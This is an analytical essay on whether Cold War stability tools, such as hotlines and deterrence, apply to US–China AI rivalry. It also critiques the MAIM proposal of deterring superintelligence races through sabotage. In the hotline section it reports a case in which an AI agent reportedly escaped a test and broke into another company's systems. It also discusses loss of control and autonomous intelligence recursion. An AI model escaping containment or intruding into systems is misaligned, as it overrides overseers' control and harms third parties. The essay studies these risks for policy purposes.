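# Whether the mechanisms that kept the Cold War stable can work in the US–China rivalry over AI

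## What kept the Cold War rivalry stable

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1940s until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Both states built enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other, and both fought or paid for wars in places such as Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, but they never went to war with each other directly. Strategists still argue about why. The question has practical importance again because the United States and China now compete over artificial intelligence (AI), and officials and scholars have looked to the Cold War for ways to manage that rivalry. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel, a line for warnings about AI systems that cause or threaten serious harm. The hotline between Washington and Moscow is an obvious precedent.

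Anyone who wants to borrow from the Cold War needs some idea of which parts of it kept the rivalry stable. Most of the vocabulary for explaining this still comes from two bodies of theory from around 1960. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote about the number of great powers, and the economist Thomas Schelling wrote about the fear of being attacked first.

### What "stable" means

Strategists took the word "stable" from elementary physics, as Schelling recalled in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013). A marble at the bottom of a bowl is in stable equilibrium because it returns to its place when pushed, while a marble balanced on a dome is in unstable equilibrium because any push makes it roll off. A rivalry can be hostile and full of incidents but still stable, as long as a shock, such as a false radar reading or a plane shot down over foreign territory,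 does not grow into a war.

People have since stretched the term "strategic stability". Some use it to mean the absence of war between nuclear states, and others use it to mean peaceful relations in general. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, argues for a much narrower meaning with two parts. Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first, even when war seems near. Arms-race stability means that neither side has an incentive to enlarge or improve its nuclear force out of fear that its rival would gain by striking first in a future crisis.

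A rivalry can be stable in a crisis and still produce an arms race. Suppose both sides keep their missiles on submarines that nobody can find, but one side starts work on a promising missile defence. Neither side has a reason to strike now, but the rival of the side building the defence has a reason to build more missiles over the next ten years, in case the defence works.

Acton observes that both kinds of instability arise when governments act on the same worry at different speeds. A government that doubts its weapons would survive an attack can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours or days, move them closer to the enemy over months, or build more over years. In October 1969, during a border conflict with the Soviet Union, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao put China's nuclear forces on alert because he feared an imminent Soviet nuclear attack. In August 1978 the United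 States raised the alert level at five bomber bases, and then dispersed their aircraft, after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast. Steps like these protect the force, but they can look like preparations for an attack to a nervous rival, and they make an accidental or unauthorised launch somewhat more likely.

In a joint statement of June 1990, Washington and Moscow described stability as "removing incentives for a nuclear first strike". Arbatov (2022), a Russian arms-control specialist who quotes the statement, dates the concept to the arms talks of the late 1980s. It became agreed diplomatic language then, but American strategists had worked out the idea thirty years earlier. Much of the Chinese literature that Acton surveyed treats balance and symmetry as part of the concept, and concludes that it cannot simply be transferred to a relationship in which the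 United States is the stronger party. If the United States offers China "strategic stability", Chinese negotiators may therefore think the term presupposes an equality that the two countries do not have.

### Waltz's case for two powers

In *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, Waltz (1964) argued that a bipolar order, in which two states are far stronger than all others, is safer than a world with several dominant states. Many of his colleagues thought several were safer because shifting alignments soften the hostility between any two states. Waltz thought shifting alignments were the danger, because they leave governments unsure who will side with whom.

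When there are several great powers, a government has to work out which of them threaten it, which will side with it and which will stay out of a war. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union could each hope that another country would take on the burden of stopping Germany. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union each knew which state they had to deter, and that no third country could do it for them.

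When only two states count, a gain for one anywhere in the world looks like a loss to the other, so each watches the other constantly. Crises recur, and Waltz took this as a good sign. Frequent small confrontations meant that the two sides were answering each other's moves early, while the stakes were still modest, instead of letting changes pile up until only a war could reverse them. The drawback is overreaction. In a later essay, *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, first published in 1988, Waltz judged overreaction a lesser evil than the miscalculations of a world with several great powers, since it costs money and at worst leads to some limited wars. Koreans and Vietnamese, who lived through such wars, might have disagreed, but his claim was about war between the great powers themselves.

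In a bipolar order, a superpower can restrain its weaker allies, so their conflicts need not draw it into a great-power war. In 1914, Germany needed Austria-Hungary too badly to let it be humiliated, so Austria's quarrel with Serbia became Germany's war. In the Suez crisis of 1956, by contrast, the United States opposed Britain and France, its two most important allies, when they joined Israel in attacking Egypt. It put heavy financial pressure on Britain and got both countries to withdraw. It could do this because its own safety did not depend on British or French troops.

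Waltz's argument explains why each superpower could read its situation fairly accurately, but it explains less about a crisis in which both governments see the situation clearly and are frightened by it. In later work, Waltz named nuclear weapons as a second cause of the long peace, alongside bipolarity. Schelling studied how those weapons could calm a rivalry when they could just as easily have inflamed it.

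### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960; reissued as Schelling, 1980), sets out the problem. It opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or may think the householder expects him to shoot, so either might fire in what he would sincerely call self-defence.

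Schelling assigned numbers to the outcomes to see whether this fear could trap two calm and rational governments. Each cell below shows an outcome's value to side A, then to side B.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| A strikes | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Peace is the best result for both sides. Even a successful surprise attack is worth only half as much, so neither side has a basic reason to start a war.

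Now suppose there is some chance, *p*, that B will attack even though it should not. Its leaders might be irrational, or someone might launch by mistake. If A waits, it gets peace with probability 1 − *p* and suffers a surprise attack with probability *p*. If A strikes, it gains the value of surprise unless B is also attacking, in which case it gets zero. When *p* is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 to A and striking is worth 0.4, so A waits. When *p* is 0.8, waiting is worth −0.2 and striking is worth 0.1, so A strikes. The two choices are equally good when *p* is 0.5.

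The general rule is short. Write *h* for the value of landing a successful surprise, and −*h* for the cost of suffering one. A side prefers to wait only as long as

*p* < 1 − *h*.

The bigger the advantage of going first, the less suspicion it takes to start a war. If *h* is 0.9, a one-in-ten chance that the other side will attack is enough. Only one side needs to be afraid. Once A has reason to strike, B can work that out, and B's best move is then to strike too, even if B wasn't worried at first.

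Schelling found that layers of "he thinks we think" do not multiply a small danger into a large one among calculating players who both know the basic odds. He had expected that they would. Either the original chance of an irrational attack is high enough to justify striking without the extra layers, or it is too low and both sides can see that.

The spiral returns when the players have to rely on imperfect warning. Every warning system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and for a given budget a government can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A government that grows more afraid of surprise will demand less evidence before it treats a radar signal as an attack, which makes it more likely to launch by mistake. Its rival notices the higher risk and lowers its own standard of evidence, which raises the danger for the first government again. Each adjustment is sensible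 on its own, but together they make both sides more likely to be destroyed because of a false alarm.

Both sides would do better if they agreed to wait for firmer evidence of an attack, but Schelling noted that neither could check that the other was keeping its word. Instructions about how sure to be before firing are mostly hidden, unlike radars. He suggested working on the parts that a rival can observe, even if that meant one side paying for improvements to the other's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault, where if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

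### How assured retaliation removes the fear

Assured retaliation, also called second-strike capability, is the ability to strike back with devastating force after absorbing an attack. Schelling distinguished a balance in which either side can destroy the other from one in which both can do so no matter who strikes first. Only the second is stable. Two gunfighters are in an unstable balance because the one who draws faster survives. If each were certain to live long enough to shoot back accurately, drawing faster would give no advantage, and neither would have much reason to fear that the other was about to draw.

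In the terms of the table, assured retaliation pushes *h* towards zero. The victim's weapons survive to retaliate, so the attacker gains nothing by surprise and the victim loses nothing by having waited. As *h* falls to zero, the limit 1 − *h* rises to one, and no suspicion short of certainty makes striking first worthwhile. The warning spiral also weakens, because a government whose missiles would survive an attack can wait to find out whether a warning is false.

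Some odd conclusions follow, and several of them shaped American policy. A missile that can hit only cities is in this sense a defensive weapon, because it gives its owner no reason to strike first. It is less dangerous than a missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos. A state should also want its enemy's weapons to be safe from attack. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviets were developing systems no first strike could destroy. He explained that Moscow would consider attacking only if it believed it was vulnerable.

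Possessing nuclear weapons does not automatically bring this stability. In 1951 the United States had 428 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union 25, by the count in Michael Gerson's chapter of Colby and Gerson, yet American officials were deeply worried about a Soviet surprise attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) explained why having many weapons was not enough. A force can retaliate successfully only if it can run safely in peacetime at a bearable cost, survive the attack, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there and destroy its targets despite any shelters the enemy has built. Wohlstetter calculated that even a well-sheltered bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving an attack by ten thousand missiles, disputing the journalist Richard Rovere's claim that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter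 an enemy with that many. The United States went on to keep some bombers always in the air, put solid-fuelled missiles in hardened silos and send others to sea in submarines.

*Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a critical essay on Schelling's legacy, finds the history behind Schelling's theory of stability weak. His generation based its idea of surprise attack on Pearl Harbor and its idea of accidental war on July 1914. Yet war between Japan and the United States was plainly coming well before December 1941, and most historians now think that governments chose the First World War rather than stumbling into it because of mobilisation timetables. The essay also points out that Schelling did not consistently want calm. In July 1961 he advised President Kennedy that any use of nuclear weapons over Berlin should aim to raise the shared risk of all-out war until the Soviets backed down.

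Acton replies to the historical charge that supporters of stability claimed only that if politics has already brought two states close to war, neither should feel pressed to attack by fear that the other will strike first. They never claimed that weapons alone cause wars. That seems right, but it also limits what the theory explains. Assured retaliation is a reason to think that a bad crisis would have been less dangerous than it might otherwise have been. It explains little about how often crises occur. According to a well-known argument, the stability-instability paradox, it may even make smaller conflicts more frequent, since both sides trust that these will not go nuclear. Other explanations of the peace, including luck, remain possible.

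### Four supports

Assured retaliation calms a rival only if the rival knows about it. Schelling thought a state should let its enemy see for itself that it was not preparing an attack. Even a well-informed government still has to manage a crisis, when, as CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, notes, routine military preparations can work against the political steps meant to prevent a war. Four other mechanisms therefore supported the balance of weapons, and these are the ones the United States and China might reuse.

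- A clear adversary, which is Waltz's contribution. Each government knew whom it had to deter and who would answer its moves, so neither was likely to start a war by misjudging who would oppose it.
- Observable arsenals. Each side could count most of the other's missile silos, bombers and submarines with its national technical means, chiefly satellites, and arms-control treaties later relied on that ability. A government that could see that neither side was able to disarm the other had less reason to strike out of fear, or to build against weapons that existed only in its estimates.
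- Crisis channels such as the 1963 hotline. Leaders could use them to explain an alarming move, or ask about one, before the other side settled on the worst interpretation.
- Learned crisis management. Through frights such as the Cuban missile crisis, and through years of talks, both governments came to change their beliefs and practices, a process that scholars call nuclear learning. Leaders who had learned to keep a tight hold on their own forces and to leave the opponent a way out were less likely to lose control of the next confrontation.

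The rivalry over AI starts from a different position. American companies build the most capable AI models. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months. Both states also have nuclear weapons, so a crisis between them over AI would be a crisis between two nuclear powers from the start.

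## The view that Cold War crisis tools can be adapted to AI

Of the four mechanisms that supported the Cold War balance, the crisis channel looks easiest to copy. The United States and China can agree to talk by phone in a crisis even though they cannot count each other's AI models and have not spent decades learning each other's habits. Some analysts in both countries therefore propose borrowing the tools the superpowers used to warn each other and explain their actions, without adopting the rest of the Cold War analogy. Their argument can hold even if AI has almost nothing else in common with nuclear weapons, as long as each government could misread what the other's systems do.

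Strategists call these tools confidence-building measures. They include notifications, rules of conduct and exchanges of data that make a rival's actions easier to interpret. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, judges the incident channel of September 2026 as a confidence-building measure, not as arms control. The channel does not slow either country's AI work or change the balance between them, and it has no means of verification or enforcement. These limits also make such a channel possible between rivals. A government that expects its rival to break promises can still set one up, because doing so involves no promise about its AI programme.

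### The argument

The United States and the Soviet Union built their crisis channels while they were aiming missiles at each other. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, sent his telegrams by Western Union messenger, and later recalled praying that the man would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) uses the story to explain why the two governments signed the hotline agreement of 1963. Leaders later used the line during the Six Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1971 the two governments also agreed to report nuclear accidents and give warning of planned missile launches. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), Washington even shared technology for permissive action links, the locks that stop anyone without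 authority from setting off a nuclear weapon, because American officials wanted Soviet weapons to be harder to launch by accident.

These measures depended on the two sides' shared interest in avoiding a war that neither had chosen, not on shared values. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* explains their purpose in the same way. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, finds that the United States and China share this interest when it comes to AI. Xiao worries about an erroneous warning, or a cyber action that an AI system takes without orders. The government on the receiving end might have little time to work out whether it was under attack. In Schelling's account, a side strikes once it thinks an attack by the other is likely enough.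 An unexplained failure makes an attack seem more likely, and a prompt explanation can make it seem less likely again.

Xiao points to a recent case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Responders contained it with help from an open model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. If the agent had broken into a Chinese bank instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the US government had sent it.

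A government that had deliberately launched an attack would also claim it was a malfunction. A hotline call is therefore convincing only if the caller gives the other side something it can check or use, such as which system is involved and how to shut it out. An attacker would not want to reveal that. This is a good reason to have engineers as well as diplomats at both ends of the line.

Supporters also stress that a channel requires little of either government. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), call it one of the cheapest instruments either government has. Some opponents of AI agreements accept the idea too. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* backs crisis channels but warns Washington against enforceable limits, which rivals could use to catch up. It cites the Washington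 Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, both of which began as talks, as cautionary examples. But a government that gave up nothing to join a channel also loses little by not answering, as Beijing has done in past crises. Ruhl concedes this and takes it as a reason to work harder at building a habit of use.

The last step in the argument is that a channel has to exist before a crisis. The Defense Telephone Link, the line between the two militaries, requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, as Elmgren and Koh point out. Neither government could settle in the middle of an emergency what counts as an incident or who should answer. RAND draws a similar lesson from cooperation on nuclear locks, which worked with the Soviet Union after years of contact between American and Soviet experts but stalled with China and Pakistan, where the Americans had no such history, although circumstances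 tended to favour sharing. This evidence is suggestive but thin, because earlier contact was not the only difference between the cases. RAND reports that American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

### Who would call, and about what

Ruhl's proposal is the closest to the 1963 hotline. National leaders would speak to each other about both civilian and military AI systems, either on a new line or on an existing one with an explicit agreement to discuss AI. He gives two examples of what might prompt a call. In one, an American autonomous craft malfunctions or loses touch with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell Chinese commanders that its behaviour is unintended. In the other, China learns that a company in a third country has trained an advanced AI system that is amassing money on the stock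 markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China calls Washington, and the two governments may have only minutes to act together.

Ruhl would add an agreement like the one of 1971, under which each side could notify the other of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. When he wrote, a 2023 executive order required American companies to report large training runs to the US government, so Washington had information it could share. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His June 2026 order began an evaluation process, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that it is voluntary. Washington would now need new domestic rules before it could carry out this part of Ruhl's plan.

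Elmgren and Koh propose connecting specialist officials rather than leaders. For the United States, they suggest the State Department, which already runs the US end of a nuclear notification centre set up with Moscow, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with the leading AI developers. Their Chinese counterparts would be the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which reviews AI models before release. Elmgren and Koh chose civilian agencies because they expect political quarrels to disrupt military contacts sooner. Choosing the agencies may be harder than it looks, because Asia Society lists nine American bodies with some part in governing the most capable models and finds that none is clearly responsible for negotiating with a rival about the models' risks.

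A call would follow a sudden event in which an AI system malfunctions, falls into the wrong hands or behaves unexpectedly, endangering life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. Elmgren and Koh have in mind cases such as criminals stealing and spreading a leading model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work), or a hijacked AI system attacking infrastructure in several countries. They exclude slow deterioration and attacks that one state has clearly made on the other. Callers would share technical facts without arguing about who was to blame.

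These rules would keep the line out of most political fights, but they might also make real calls very rare. The Hugging Face escape, for example, probably would not have met the threshold. Keeping the line working would then depend on the routine exchanges that Elmgren and Koh want. The ban on discussing blame would also make it easier for a government to admit an accident than to ask the other, "Is this yours?" The Cold War hotline could carry both kinds of message.

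Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also published by IAPS, proposes a broader plan. The two governments would meet regularly to agree definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information, write the procedure for notifications and review each incident afterwards. The plan is modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea and in the air. Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, with subgroups of technical officials, companies, and civilian and military cybersecurity specialists. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as Ruhl's stray craft, while the new body would handle a stolen model. Godek and Elmgren conclude from past US–China talks that a dialogue can last if it meets regularly, keeps to a narrow subject and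 gives both sides something they value. The review after each incident seems especially useful because it most resembles how the superpowers learned from their Cold War scares.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, emphasises frequent contact. In *Before the first AI crisis*, published as the September summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in their full title that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Steve Kelly, a retired FBI agent who has served on the National Security Council staff, had already been trying this unofficially. In April he went to Shanghai and Beijing with two other American specialists to discuss loss of control, the risk that AI systems become too autonomous and capable for people to oversee and correct. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe conversations with researchers, officials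 and company representatives, and insist that common cause on this risk is "not a concession". Kelly presented a method, adapted from intelligence work, for spotting early signs of a loss of control. If both governments watched for the same signs, they would have reason to call each other before any harm occurred, and well before they would need Elmgren and Koh's line.

### The Chinese conditions

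Chinese scholars ask for much the same mechanisms. Xiao would start with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and develop them into something more formal. China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) reports that her colleague Sun Chenghao wants the two governments to name the responsible departments and specify which incidents require notice, and that Zhou Bo, at the same centre, wants clear conditions for making contact. These views are not official policy, but they help shape the debate in Beijing.

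In *Shared safety responsibility* (2026), Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets out the terms most fully, asking for reciprocity, boundaries and openness. By reciprocity she means that both countries write the standards. They could compare testing methods and ways of reporting incidents, but China could not accept American test results as international rules, or safety checks as a pretext for auditing a model's weights, training data or core engineering. Within her boundaries, the two countries could discuss subjects such as cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command, but neither government could cite AI security as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. Openness means including the United Nations and developing countries.

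Most of this fits the American proposals. A voluntary emergency line needs no audits, and if the two sides draft their definitions together, as Godek and Elmgren suggest, neither submits to the other's rules. Elmgren and Koh do want a two-member channel, to keep it simple, but two governments can share an emergency line and still debate general rules at the UN.

The disagreement is sharper over military matters and sanctions. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) thinks mutual transparency about nuclear and other strategic weapons is unlikely in the near term, and would start with civilian risks. On the military side, he would build on the two governments' 2024 agreement that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If he is right, Ruhl's proposed notice of new military systems would be hard to agree on. Xiao asks Washington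 to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, and to protect participating scientists from later travel problems. She also criticises Beijing for not setting out a clear agenda of its own.

American proponents are wary of linking the talks to trade restrictions. According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the US brought technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy officials who wanted export controls lifted. Singer would refuse any deal that trades advanced chips for safety commitments. Xiao is asking only for a pause before meetings, but an American official could easily interpret that as the same demand.

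### Whether talks help the rival

A common objection in Washington is that safety talks would teach China how to build better AI. RAND takes this seriously because many safety techniques also improve a model. Human ratings can train a model to follow any set of values, including the Communist Party's. A test of whether a model can hack could also be used to train it to hack. Research into how models work internally has sometimes led to more efficient designs, which would help Chinese companies short of chips. Chinese researchers would probably make most of these discoveries themselves, but RAND argues that even a few months' lead could matter.

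Proponents would be selective about what to discuss. RAND would avoid technical cooperation and keep to subjects such as risk-management procedures and incident reporting, where Washington might learn something, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it. Singer would go further and compare ways of organising red teams, the testers who try to make a model misbehave. He would withhold specialist knowledge in fields like biology and the methods testers use to extract sensitive data from a model, and he would have the AI companies help officials decide what is safe to discuss. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

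This deals fairly well with leaks of know-how, but it helps less when the incident is itself a secret. A government that reports stolen weights admits that one of its companies lost them and tells its rival that someone else has a copy. Elmgren and Koh rely on both governments fearing such events about equally, and they see signs of that, but governments would be most tempted to keep quiet in some of the cases that matter most.

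*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that talks would also give Washington some insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may win support in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to say less.

The other half of the objection is that talks let Beijing look responsible while it races ahead. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, replies in a May 2026 commentary that diplomacy also lets a government deliver firm warnings, which can strengthen deterrence. But CNAS (2026) acknowledges China's poor record on earlier commitments, such as the 2015 agreement on cybersecurity. An incident line contains no comparable promise about conduct, so a government that planned to cheat would gain less from joining one. Beijing could still cite a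 friendly dialogue as a reason to delay export controls. The Americans' main protection is to keep export controls out of the talks, as Singer proposes.

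## The view that the threat of sabotage can deter a race to superintelligence

A hotline is less useful when one government believes the other is about to win a race for dominance than when both fear an accident. For that situation, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) draws on the Cold War's nuclear deterrence rather than its crisis channels. It proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

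The three use "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since September 2026, the Trump administration has used "super intelligence" much more broadly, as its official term for AI of any kind.

### Why a state might attack a rival's AI project

The fear is that a state with sole possession of superintelligence could use superhuman AI scientists and engineers to invent and field new weapons faster than its rivals could respond. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the possible result to the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, suggests that sole possession might even undermine nuclear deterrence. It says that an American promise of peaceful use would not reassure Russia.

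The developer might also lose control of the superintelligence, which would endanger other countries. A government therefore has a reason to stop a rival's project whether it expects the project to succeed or to go wrong, whereas in an ordinary arms race it would benefit from a rival's failure.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect both dangers to peak during an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do AI research with full autonomy and design their own successors. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and his colleague Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could get decisively ahead, because American and Chinese capabilities are probably only months apart. The reply is that a country that began a recursion could speed up its research enough to turn a small lead into a very large one.

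### The ladder and its conditions

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to act before a rival builds superintelligence. The mildest responses are covert operations that degrade training runs, followed by open cyberattacks and then physical attacks. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney describes the physical attacks as strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that frontier training needs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the proposal treats them as a last resort. Escalating in steps lets a government show growing alarm, and gives the rival a chance to stop, before anyone does something irreversible.

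States have sabotaged dangerous programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases are good evidence that states will sabotage a programme they fear, but weak evidence about what happens when the target is a major nuclear power, because none of the targets could have destroyed the saboteur's country in return.

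MAIM relies on the threat to stop a rival's project from succeeding, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Despite the similar name, mutual assured destruction (MAD) works differently, deterring a nuclear attack with the threat of devastating punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. The threat works only while the projects are vulnerable, and they think today's are. Frontier models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and too hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

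For deterrence to work, proponents say, states should spell out the escalation ladder, tie each threat to a concrete security interest, and keep talking about where the red lines are. They should avoid protecting their AI projects in ways a rival might take for preparation to break away. In the more stable versions, states would also accept verification, such as checks on the location of chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect the arrangement to last for ever, but hope it can hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

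### When a mistake becomes an attack

A regime of this kind depends on what each government believes about the other, and a small calculation shows how much a wrong belief can matter. Let *q* be a government's estimate of the chance that its rival will break out, reaching superintelligence alone. Let *D* be the loss if that happens, and *C* the expected cost of striking to prevent it. If a strike is sure to work, the government strikes when

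*q* × *D* > *C*,

or, put differently, when *q* is greater than *C*/*D*.

If *D* is 100 and *C* is 20, the threshold is 0.2. A government that puts the chance of a breakout at 0.1 holds back. If its analysts misread a new data centre and raise the estimate to 0.3, it attacks, even though the rival's plans have not changed. If *C* is instead 90, as it might be under assured retaliation, the threshold rises to 0.9 and the same mistake does not lead to an attack.

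In Schelling's model a government strikes because it expects to be attacked, whereas in a race to superintelligence it would strike because it expects to fall hopelessly behind. Political scientists call wars fought for this second reason preventive wars. The government would still have that reason to strike even if its rival truthfully said that it planned no attack.

Leaders' estimates of *q* and *D* depend partly on what they have heard about AI. The newsletter Import AI, discussing RAND's research on preventive attack, points out that explaining to leaders how powerful AI might become could itself make an attack more likely. Keeping them ignorant is hardly a better policy, but this risk should concern anyone who describes superintelligence to defence ministries as a war-winning weapon.

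### Red lines and warning

Michael Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and a third RAND colleague criticised MAIM in 2025, and Mazarr restated their case early in 2026 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that there is no obvious point in AI development at which to attack, and that no government is likely to have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war. In his view, each side would study the other with near paranoia, and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

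Hendrycks and Khoja answer that their proposal does have a red line, the intelligence recursion, and that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable".

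These comparisons help less than they seem to. Everyone can see when a power grid has gone down, but a recursion would happen inside a company's data centres, and since companies already use AI to assist their AI research, the change to full autonomy might be gradual. Courts decide what "reasonable" means when people disagree, but there is no court that both Washington and Beijing would obey on whether a research programme had become fully autonomous.

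MAIM also depends on how fast a recursion unfolds. In *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. But they fear a recursion because the leader might gain an overwhelming advantage shortly after starting one. MAIM therefore needs a breakout slow enough for rivals to notice and interrupt, yet too fast for them to simply catch up. Mazarr doubts that a breakout will happen at all. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with no single point at which one country gains absolute power.

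*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, focuses on how hard it is to track a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden advances make conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that the race would be safer if rivals spelled out the escalation ladder and verified each other's claims.

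This reply leaves out the effect that changing norms would have on the threshold. Verification would help by making large errors in *q* rarer. But Hendrycks and Khoja also expect, and welcome, a change in norms that would lead governments to see disrupting a superintelligence project as legitimate self-defence. An attack would then have milder diplomatic and domestic consequences, which would reduce *C*. If *C* fell from 20 to 8, the threshold would fall to 0.08, and a government with the original estimate of 0.1 would attack without having made any error. Whether MAIM makes the rivalry safer depends on whether verification or the change in norms comes first, and attitudes to sabotage could change much sooner than two suspicious governments could agree on inspections.

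### Would the threat stop a determined rival?

Rehman and his colleagues also doubted that the threat would deter governments. Halting a project to avoid sabotage means losing it anyway, while carrying on leaves some chance of success. Mazarr added that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could probably block any attack that followed.

Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM can be useful even if a rival keeps racing. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and might choose less dangerous methods if threats focused on the recursion. If it ignored warnings and minor sabotage, other states would at least know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja still believe that in practice no state would press on against such a response. Their fallback position is more modest, since MAIM would then only slow a determined racer and reveal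 its intentions.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal reason why racing is so hard to deter. In a nuclear standoff, a country that waits survives. A first strike pays only if the prize exceeds

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *K*) / *π*,

where *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, *K* is the cost of retaliation and *I* is the cost of mounting the attack. Set *I* to zero and *K* to 100. With an even chance of success, the prize has to be worth more than 100. With a one-in-ten chance, it has to be worth more than 900. In the paper's model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, the size of the possible disaster drops out of the formula. A country that holds back does not make the disaster less likely, because its rival may cause it anyway. Seen this way, MAIM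 is an attempt to bring back a penalty that the race lacks.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Root (2026), gives reason to doubt that the threat of sabotage would calm the rivalry. Root treats the American and Chinese pursuit of AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in the model the two sides sabotage each other year after year, whereas MAIM's supporters hope the threat will make sabotage unnecessary. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once Root includes dangers that both sides share, such as misuse and loss of control. The outcome of such a game depends on the payoffs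 its author assigns, but this one matches the history of espionage fairly well.

### Should data centres be hard to destroy?

Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the most escalatory threats are a bluff. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest sites are hard to hide because of their size and heat. They seem right that a government could wreck a few of these sites, but Mazarr also seems right that this might not be enough if training can be spread across many.

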